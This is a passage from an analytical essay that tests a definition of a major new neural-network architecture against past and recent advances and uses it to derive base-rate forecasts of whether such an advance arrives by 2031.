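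A minimum gain of ten is a compromise, higher than the 7.2 that Ho and colleagues estimate for the transformer but far below the 77 from Gundlach and colleagues. A yes result would therefore win Altman's bet only on a lenient reading. A stricter reader could do one more run with 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to test whether the gain reaches 77.

The mechanism clause uses a logarithmic scale because gains from separate improvements multiply. A new design usually comes with better settings and other small improvements, which the clause allows as long as the named mechanism accounts for most of the result. The rule on prior components lets both forgotten designs and new arrangements of old parts qualify.

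The replication clause requires only one outside team because the test has a fixed target and leaves little room for interpretation. The panel only compares two descriptions of a network. If evidence is missing, the question resolves as no, because voiding it would push forecasts towards whatever companies are most willing to reveal.

### What a replication would cost

An Nvidia H200, a common chip for this work, can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in theory and about 4 × 10¹⁴ in a well-run training job. The reference run therefore takes:

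10²² / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 7,000 GPU-hours

Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, price an hour on this chip at $3. At that rate a full test costs about as much as a new car:

| Run | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, once | 10²² | 6,900 | $21,000 |
| Candidate, three times | 3 × 10²¹ | 2,100 | $6,300 |
| Candidate without its mechanism | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 2,200 | $6,600 |
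| Total | | 11,200 | $34,000 |

The last run gets 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than a single candidate run, to test clause 5. If the altered design still misses the reference's loss, its gain is below about 3.2, as the clause requires. Tuning and salaries are extra, but a university group could afford this. If the candidate's budget were 10²² FLOP instead, the reference would need 10²³, and that run alone would cost about $210,000.

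### Six past advances

To back-test the definition, suppose the question had opened on 1 January of the year each advance appeared, with the same five-year term and the best published method at the time as its reference. AlexNet classified images, so its test needs an error rate instead of the loss on text.

| Advance | Verdict | When a resolver could have ruled | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|
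| AlexNet (2012) | No | End of 2017, when the time for evidence ran out | Compute |
| Attention (2014) | No | End of 2019, for the same reason | Compute |
| Transformer (2017) | Yes, but late | 2020 at the earliest | Compute |
| Chinchilla rebalancing (2022) | No | March 2022 | Mechanism |
| Learning from human feedback (2022) | No | March 2022 | Mechanism |
| Reasoning models (2024) | No | September 2024 | Mechanism |

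The verdict on AlexNet is wrong. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet missed the right answer on 15.3% of the test images when allowed five guesses per image, while the runner-up, which used hand-designed features, missed it on 26.2%. But 10²² FLOP is more than 10,000 times what AlexNet used, and nobody would have used that much compute on the older method.

A smaller budget might not have helped either. AlexNet probably needed more compute than its rivals, but it could turn extra compute into accuracy when they couldn't. Clause 4 measures how little compute a new method needs to match the old one, so it misses an advance whose main benefit is raising the best achievable performance.

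Attention is a less clear case. When Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added it to a recurrent translator in 2014, the translator's score rose from 17.8 to 26.8 BLEU. That is a large improvement, but converting it into a compute-equivalent gain would require loss curves for both systems. The definition's "no" may be a false negative, or the gain may have been less than tenfold.

The other three advances did not change the network, so a resolver could have rejected them on publication. The rebalancing would also have failed because its gain was too small. The formula of Gundlach and colleagues gives a gain of 3.4 at 10²² FLOP, rising to ten only at about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

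Learning from human feedback shows how much the apparent size of an advance depends on the measure. In March 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Measured by human preference, the method was equivalent to making the model more than 100 times larger, but it didn't improve the loss on ordinary text, because it doesn't make a model better at predicting what people write.

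All three rejections are correct for a question about architecture, but at least the last two would be false negatives if the question covered methods of any kind.

### Why the transformer would have passed so late

Testing the transformer in 2017 would first have required training an LSTM with 10²² FLOP, over 400 times the roughly 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP that Google's 2016 system used for English–German translation. Gundlach and colleagues use a trend in which the compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year and reaches 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023. On that trend, 10²² FLOP became an ordinary amount of compute for a notable model around the end of 2022, when the period for gathering evidence was about to end. The richest laboratories reached that scale earlier, since GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020.

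The transformer was close to meeting the definition in 2017, and only the reference run was missing. On the fitted curves, an early transformer needs only about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly twice what the larger model in the 2017 paper used, to match an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP. The gain would also have been large enough, because Hernandez and Brown's ninefold gain over Google's system would grow to more than 20-fold at 10²² FLOP if it rose with compute as the curves suggest.

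Lowering the compute to 10²⁰ FLOP, which Google could have used in 2017, would loosen the clause. But at about that level the transformer's gain over Google's system was nine, so it would have narrowly failed. Tying the clause to the compute budgets of the time works no better. If the trend continues, notable models will use about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2027, some 370 times the 10²² in the question. Dividing the trend's 2017 level by 370 gives about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, where the fitted curves put the transformer's gain over a plain LSTM at only about seven.

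The clause would have worked better if it had accepted measurements at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP and let the resolver extrapolate the line to 10²². A gain of nine at 10²⁰ would have extrapolated to about 28 at 10²², or to between 21 and 37 if the slope were off by a quarter in either direction. The transformer could then have passed in 2018.

Judging a method by its projected gain risks false positives. A method with a gain of 4 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 8 at 10²⁰ would be on course for 16 and would pass, even if its gain then stayed at 8. The risk isn't worth taking in 2027, because the real test costs only $34,000.

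A test at 10²² FLOP may be too small to detect some future advances. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. If a successor had a gain of 3 at 10²² FLOP and improved with compute as the early transformer did, it would reach a gain of 10 at about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The reference run at that scale would cost around $2.7 million. The question uses the smaller test, which risks some false negatives, because outsiders can afford it.

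### Four recent claims

Developers made the following claims in 2025 and 2026, so suppose the question had opened on 1 January 2025 with a reference from the end of 2024. Its deadline would still be three years away, so a candidate that falls short today could qualify before then.

Pathway's BDH-CQ reads the worked examples of a puzzle one after another and updates a memory *S*. It then repeats a calculation on an internal workspace *H* and writes down only the answer:

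Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)

Engdahl and colleagues report that BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 (29.5%) within two attempts, for $0.0007 each. Its cost advantage over GPT 5.6 Luna fell from 57-fold to 11-fold when OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, although neither model had changed. Prices are therefore a poor measure of an architecture. BDH-CQ also trained only on puzzles of this kind, while Luna is a general model.

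Two co-authors from outside Pathway reproduced the score without access to the model's weights. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the transformer paper, told Live Science that he had replicated the results. So the score is probably real, but attributing it to the architecture would still require comparing the model with a transformer of the same size and training.

The question would also require a loss on text and a test without the new mechanism. Outsiders can't measure the loss or run the test, because Pathway keeps the exact update rules and the training recipe secret. Engdahl and colleagues mention early experiments with up to 600 billion parameters, which confirmed "Transformer-like scaling laws". If that means the same slope as a transformer's, the gain is constant, and the model would need a tenfold lead at every size.

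The text requirement is fair even for a puzzle solver, because Pathway calls the design "post-transformer" and plans to build a language model with it. The disclosure requirement is also fair, because nobody can replicate a method that is kept secret.

Subquadratic, a company in Miami, makes its claim about long texts. Its model SubQ-1.1-Small uses sparse attention, selecting which tokens each token attends to based on the text's content. In *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues measured one attention layer, which needed 64.5 times fewer FLOP than full attention at a million tokens but only 2.1 times fewer at 32,000. Below about 16,000 tokens, the layer is no faster than a good implementation of full attention. The model found a single fact hidden in 12 million tokens in 98% of 50 trials.

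Even with a 64.5-fold saving in attention at a million tokens, total training compute would fall tenfold only if attention had accounted for 91% of it. Subquadratic also conceded, according to the business news site Verdict, that it hadn't trained the model from scratch. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) explains that the company started from an existing open-weight model, replaced the attention and trained further on about a trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that further training would exceed 10²¹ FLOP for any model that uses more than about 170 million parameters per token.

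The original model's compute should count, because much of the information in SubQ-1.1-Small presumably comes from that model. Testing a model built for long documents on stretches of 8,192 tokens is less fair, so an author who cares about such documents should add a second question that uses a million tokens. The data company Appen has checked the benchmark scores, but the technical report doesn't explain how the selection works. According to Verdict, the claim that the model's compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text is unverified.

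Fujitsu's PHOTON generates text more efficiently than a transformer. It groups tokens into larger units and works at several levels of detail, so it reads far fewer stored keys and values. *PHOTON* (2025) reports up to 1,000 times the throughput of a transformer per unit of memory, and Fujitsu's *A Hierarchical Architecture Achieves Up to 475× Higher Output Tokens per GPU* (2026) reports up to 475 times per GPU when the system handles many queries together. The faster generation somewhat reduces output quality. Fujitsu claims better output than a transformer's only when the system combines multiple queries.

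The question requires less training compute for the same loss, and PHOTON's headline figures don't concern training. A company that runs a popular chatbot could fairly object that this ignores the compute used to generate answers. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so a model that has generated three times as many tokens as it trained on has used as much compute for answers as for training. But the requirement makes sense for Altman's comparison, because the transformer beat the LSTM in training, even though the LSTM's small fixed memory was already an advantage when generating long texts.

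Outsiders can at least rebuild PHOTON. *PHOTON-JP small v2 (247M-A101M)* is a Japanese model based on the published design, but it has no matching transformer to measure the gain against. Its developer warns against ranking the versions by their scores on Wikipedia, because some had trained on it and one had barely done so. The ranking reversed on a library of Japanese literature that none of them had trained on. The question avoids this problem by requiring that both designs be trained on the same text and tested on new texts.

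ASI-Arch uses language models to design neural network architectures. The models propose a change to DeltaNet, a linear-attention network, then write the code, train a small version and analyse the result. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 1,773 of these experiments in about 20,000 GPU-hours. They count 105 of the designs as state of the art for linear attention at 340 million parameters. They then trained five of the designs at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The best averaged 52.01 points on 14 tests, beating DeltaNet by 0.97 points, while the human-designed Mamba2 beat DeltaNet by 0.34.

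Several details make the gain less impressive. The five designs beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search, but by only 0.29 on six new tests. Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba chose for Qwen3-Next, scored 0.58 points below plain DeltaNet in the same comparison, so differences of less than a point may be mostly noise. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, but the new designs processed them 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed more memory.

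To satisfy the question, Xu and colleagues would need to compare against a transformer at a budget of 10²² FLOP, about 85 times their largest run. This budget is reasonable, because the whole test would take little more than half the GPU-hours they spent on the search. Requiring equal compute is also fair, because newer work of the same kind already does it. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a team of GPT-6 Astra agents searches for designs, and designs that use more compute per token get fewer training tokens. Its baselines are still other linear-attention networks, not a transformer.

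### Changing one clause at a time

A verdict is more trustworthy if it doesn't depend on a single number. The table shows how each change, made one at a time, affects the verdicts on the six past advances and the four recent claims.

| Change | Verdicts that flip |
|---|---|
| Compute of 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 10²² | Transformer, to no |
| Minimum gain of 5 instead of 10 | None |
| Minimum gain of 77 instead of 10 | Transformer, probably to no |
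| Term of two years instead of five | Transformer, to no |
| Dense reference instead of a mixture of experts | None of the ten, but an ordinary mixture of experts could pass |
| No mechanism clause | None |
| People's ratings or benchmarks instead of loss | None |
| Developers' own results instead of a replication | None |
| No limit on text length | None |
| Throughput instead of training compute | None so far |

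The transformer is the only case that flips, and one of its flips is awkward because it would probably fail a threshold of 77, which is its own gain over a plain LSTM. The back-test compares it with Google's much better system, over which its gain at 10²² FLOP would be between 20 and 40. Someone who takes a threshold from one comparison and a reference from another can easily write a question that the original advance would fail.

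A resolver who took the developers at their word would still reach the same result on every recent claim, because none includes a tenfold saving in training compute over a current transformer.

Changing one clause at a time also misses cases that would pass only if two clauses changed. Learning from human feedback would pass easily if the mechanism clause were removed and people's ratings replaced loss as the measure. Reasoning models would be borderline, with a gain of about ten, if the mechanism clause were removed and benchmarks replaced loss. The rebalancing would pass if the mechanism clause were removed and the minimum gain were 3. The transformer would have passed in 2017 with a minimum gain of 5 and a compute level of 10²⁰ FLOP, which is the best pair of changes for someone mainly worried about recognizing advances too late.

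The strict version therefore produced one clear false negative (AlexNet), one possible false negative (attention) and one late recognition (the transformer). It produced no false positives, but that is weak evidence in its favour because only one of the ten cases passed. To learn more about false positives, someone would have to test it on designs that looked good in small experiments but that developers later abandoned, and few people publish loss curves for those.

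## How the definition changes the forecast

A forecaster with no inside knowledge of AI research can still count past advances and assume that new ones will keep arriving at the same rate. This gives her a base rate, a starting estimate that she can adjust for other evidence. But the count depends on how she defines an advance, so two forecasters who agree about the history of machine learning can start from very different base rates.

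### From a count to a probability

Suppose advances arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that none arrives in the next *t* years is then:

e^(−λt)

Nobody knows λ, so the forecaster has to average over all the rates it might have. Before she looks at the record, she needs a weight for each rate. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which makes the weight proportional to 1/√λ. It has the advantage that the answer doesn't depend on whether she thinks in events per year or years per event. After *n* events in *T* years, the weights become proportional to:

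λ^(n − 0.5) × e^(−λT)

Averaging the chance of no event with these weights gives (T/(T + t))^(n + 0.5). The chance of at least one event is therefore:

P = 1 − (T / (T + t))^(n + 0.5)

The example question runs from 2027 to 2031, so *t* is 5. If the record covers 2013 to 2026, *T* is 14, and the record includes all the back-tested advances except AlexNet.

| Definition | Past events | Chance of at least one in five years |
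|---|---|---|
| Architecture with a gain of 77 | 0 | 14% |
| Architecture with a gain of 10 (the transformer) | 1 | 37% |
| Any important change of method | 5 | 81% |

These counts are illustrative because the back-tested cases are only a handful of famous advances, and the transformer passed only late. But all three rows use the same history, years and formula, and differ only in the definition.

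The choice of prior also matters, mostly when there are few events. A prior that gives every rate the same weight adds a whole event to the count instead of half an event. This raises a forecast of 37% to 46%, but a forecast of 81% only to 84%.

The right figure depends on the reader's purpose. Tillman (2026) argues that models which reason at length before answering have likely sped up progress in general AI capabilities. The 37% figure would mislead someone forecasting the speed of progress, because the definition behind it excludes reasoning models.

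Alexander's version of Lindy's law is the same formula with an exponent of 1. If *T* is the transformer's age, nine years, it gives 5/14, or 36%. This is close to 37% by coincidence, because Lindy's law uses only the time since the last advance and ignores how many came before.

Both calculations use a Pareto distribution, which falls off slowly and so leaves a good chance of very long waits. AI Impacts, a project that collects research on AI timelines, describes a Pareto forecast by Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), who modelled the wait for a clear sign that human-level AI is imminent. Their median wait was about 60 years, which matches the age they gave the field, as under Lindy's law.

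### The Median Group's list of insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group that studies global catastrophic risks, built an AI timeline from a count of advances. Taylor and colleagues listed the major technical insights that had plausibly contributed to AI and recorded who discovered each one. *More Insight Timelines* notes that the list goes back to China's Han dynasty. This is presumably because Chinese mathematicians of the period solved systems of linear equations by elimination.

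In the group's revised model, insights are fundamental advances in understanding that improve what machines can do without using more resources. This is close to the idea behind compute-equivalent gain, except that nobody measured the gains. According to Epoch AI's review of the main timeline models, which used figures from 2022, the trend includes discoveries that the group judged at least as significant as the LSTM. Each insight is counted from the date of its discovery, much as under the component rule for dating an advance.

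Taylor and colleagues found that insights had arrived at a roughly constant rate since 1945, so they fitted a straight line and extended it. The user then has to guess what share of the insights needed for AGI people have already found. If *N* is the number found so far, *r* the number found per year and *x* the user's guess, then:

years to wait = (N / r) × (1 − x) / x

Suppose the list has 100 insights and grows by one a year. A user who thinks we have 80% of the insights would forecast a wait of 25 years. The forecast would be 100 years at 50% and 900 years at 10%.

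Hardly any evidence bears on this guess. The closest may be a small informal survey, running since 2012, that AI Impacts summarises. The AI researchers surveyed generally estimated that their subfields had come less than 10% of the way to human-level intelligence. But progress towards human-level performance is different from the share of insights found, since the last insight might bring most of the performance. The survey also began ten years before ChatGPT.

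Users who don't want to pick a single share can use a Pareto distribution for the total number of insights needed. If the chance that the total exceeds *k* is (N/k)^α, the chance of reaching AGI within *t* years is:

1 − (N / (N + rt))^α

This is the base-rate formula with insights in place of years, and the user now has to choose α. With the same invented list, an α of 1 gives a 50% chance within 100 years, while an α of 0.2 gives a 13% chance over the same period and a median wait of 3,100 years.

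Epoch AI reports that the insights model yields a 4% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. Epoch interpolated some of the figures in its review. Eight of its staff also weighted five models by how much they trusted each one. They gave the insights model an average weight of 3%, and none gave it more than 15%. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, which estimate the compute AGI needs from brains and evolution, got 50%. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, which estimate the chance of AI from how long people have tried without success, got 28%.

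The dates may be late partly because of the assumption that extra computing power can't improve AI much further without new insights. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) argues that recent progress came more from building larger systems than from scientific breakthroughs. If so, a count of insights could grow slowly while AI improved quickly.

The model also forecasts the arrival of the last insight needed, rather than the next advance in method. If insights the size of LSTM arrive about once a year, the same list could support a forecast of over 99% for at least one more in five years and a few percent for the last one needed.

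### Are insights comparable units?

Fitting a straight line to a count of insights gives each one equal weight. An advance must be at least as significant as the LSTM to qualify, but there is no upper limit, so the transformer counts the same as an advance that barely qualifies.

The measured gains give a way to test whether one insight is worth about as much as another. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 352 for the transformer and 3.7 for DeepMind's rebalancing of parameters and text. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio between them is:

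log 352 / log 3.7 ≈ 4.5

At that scale, about four and a half rebalancings would match the gain from one transformer. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the rebalancing brought no gain, so no number of rebalancings would match a transformer. Insights therefore differ in size, and their relative sizes change with compute.

The count also depends on how finely a historian divides an advance. The transformer could be entered as one insight, or self-attention, multi-head attention and the removal of recurrence could be listed separately. With three events instead of one, the base-rate formula gives 66% instead of 37% for the same history. The constant rate since 1945 could also be partly an artefact, if people who compile such lists tend to stop after finding a similar number of discoveries for each decade.

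*More Insight Timelines* suggests adding judgements of relative importance to lists of this kind. That would help a model that needs a total, such as the Median Group's, but choosing the weights would involve guesswork. A forecast of the next qualifying advance doesn't need weights. The advances needn't be equally important as long as each one clears the same threshold and the forecaster divides past advances into events in the same way as the resolver will divide future ones. The example question does this by counting complete trained systems.

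### When the resolver gets it wrong

The chance that an advance happens differs from the chance that the question resolves yes. Let *p* be the chance of a real advance, *s* the chance that the resolver recognises a real one, and *f* the chance of a yes when there was none. Then:

P(resolves yes) = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a forecaster believes that attention and the transformer were both real advances in architecture, whatever the back-test concluded about attention. With two events in 14 years, *p* is 53%. She remembers how the strict definition missed AlexNet and sets *s* at 60%, and she puts *f* at 5%:

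0.53 × 0.60 + 0.47 × 0.05 = 0.34

Her answer to the question should be 34%, even though she thinks an advance is more likely than not. A colleague is more doubtful about the research but has more faith in the resolver. He sets *p* at 30%, *s* at 95% and *f* at 8%, which also gives 34%, so anyone who sees only the two forecasts will think they agree.

This is why forecasters should report *p* alongside their answer to the question. A government planning for a new architecture needs *p*, because the architecture will have the same effects whether or not a panel recognises it, while a trader needs the 34%. Doubts about the resolver may also explain part of the gap between the Manifold and Metaculus forecasts on the Rush–Frankle wager.

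If the forecaster publishes *s* and *f* as well, readers can recover *p*:

p = (P(resolves yes) − f) / (s − f)

The closer *s* is to *f*, the less we learn from the question's resolution about whether a real advance happened, and if they are equal we learn nothing. With the first forecaster's numbers, she would be 93% sure of a real advance after a yes, but after a no there would still be a 32% chance that one had happened and the resolver had missed it. A series of such questions that all resolved no would therefore be weaker evidence of stagnation than it looked.

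A forecaster can easily correct for scoring error twice. The 37% figure comes from a count of past cases that met the strict definition, so it already leaves out advances that the definition tends to miss. Multiplying it by *s* would remove them again. She should either count the cases that meet the definition and use the result directly, or count the advances she considers real and then apply *s* and *f*.

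### Is the rate constant?

The base-rate formula assumes that 2030 will resemble 2015. The choice of 2013 as a starting year is already suspect, because it follows AlexNet's victory by a few months. People who start the record with the deep-learning boom do so because they know how much happened afterwards. Moving the start changes the result:

| Record starts in January | Years | Strict definition | Any important change of method |
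|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 | 1 event, 35% | 6 events, 85% |
| 2013 | 14 | 1 event, 37% | 5 events, 81% |
| 2017 | 10 | 1 event, 46% | 4 events, 84% |
| 2018 | 9 | No events, 20% | 3 events, 79% |

Under the broad definition, the forecast is similar for every start year tested. Under the strict definition, moving the start from 2017 to 2018 cuts the forecast by more than half, because it excludes the only qualifying event. If AlexNet also qualified, the strict forecast with a 2012 start would be 51%.

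A start date unrelated to the events being counted is safer. Davidson considers 1956, when AI became a field of its own. The chance of another qualifying event in the next five years is 10% if the transformer is the only one since then, and 26% if three earlier advances were just as large. The longer record removes some of the hindsight, but the forecaster has to judge advances from decades in which nobody measured compute-equivalent gains.

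Davidson's approach is also useful where a definition has no past events, as with a threshold of 77. It generalises Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of 1/(m + 2) for the next trial after *m* failures. For the first trial that is 50%, which is absurd for AI research in 1956. In one generalisation, the forecaster chooses a first-trial chance *q*, and the chance after *m* failures becomes:

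1 / (m + 1/q)

With *q* at 1%, the chance of success in the next year after 70 years of failure is 0.6%, compared with 1.4% under Laplace's rule. Epoch AI points out that the result depends on what counts as a trial, which could be a calendar year or a year of one researcher's work.

The same choice affects the base-rate formula. Both the number of researchers and the compute they use have grown a great deal. To allow for this, a forecaster can replace *T* with the total effort in the record and *t* with the total effort expected during the question's term. The table is based on the number of researchers growing 20% a year, an invented figure, and compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the trend Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models.

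| Constant chance per | One past event | Five past events |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 37% | 81% |
| Researcher-year | 76% | Over 99% |
| FLOP | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Tenfold increase in compute | 37% | 81% |
| Tenfold increase, if growth slows to twofold a year | 22% | 59% |

The dates of past advances rule out a constant chance of an advance per FLOP. On this trend, researchers used 94% of the record's compute in 2025 and 2026, but all five advances came earlier. If every FLOP had the same chance of producing an advance, the probability that all five would come before 2025 would be under one in a million. An advance from 2026 may take a few years to recognise, but that delay is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy.

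A constant chance per researcher-year is harder to reject. About 56% of the researcher-years fall between 2023 and 2026, but only one of the five advances, reasoning models, came in that period. If the chance were constant, one or none would fall in that period about 12% of the time. The Median Group's list, if one trusts it, is stronger evidence against a constant chance. It shows a constant rate of insights while the number of researchers has grown enormously since 1945, so each researcher must be finding fewer than before, perhaps because the easy ones are gone. Epoch AI mentions that a straight line might be too optimistic for this reason, or too pessimistic because investment is growing.

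A constant chance of an advance per tenfold increase in compute is easier to defend than a constant chance per year, since measured gains follow compute more than time. Both give the same forecast as long as compute grows at a steady rate. The forecasts differ when growth changes, so a forecaster who expects spending on AI to level off should lower her estimate.

Automation could instead increase the rate of advances. In 2026, laboratories reported that AI was doing a growing share of their research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two timeline models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, in which automating AI research shortens timelines.

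How much AI speeds up research also depends on how long people take to do the remaining work. If AI did half the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would go twice as fast. Five years would then produce as much research as ten did before, and the forecast from one past event would rise from 37% to 55%. If AI did 90% of the work, research could go ten times as fast, and the forecast would reach 90%. That is higher than the 81% forecast from five past events without any speed-up, so a forecaster's view of automation would matter more than her choice between these two definitions.

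Such large speed-ups are far from guaranteed. Experiments still need chips and time, however quickly an AI system proposes them. AI may also first take over the work that produces small refinements, like the ASI-Arch designs that improved on a linear-attention network by less than a percentage point. In that case, the rate of advances under a broad definition could rise while the rate under a definition that requires a new architecture hardly changed.
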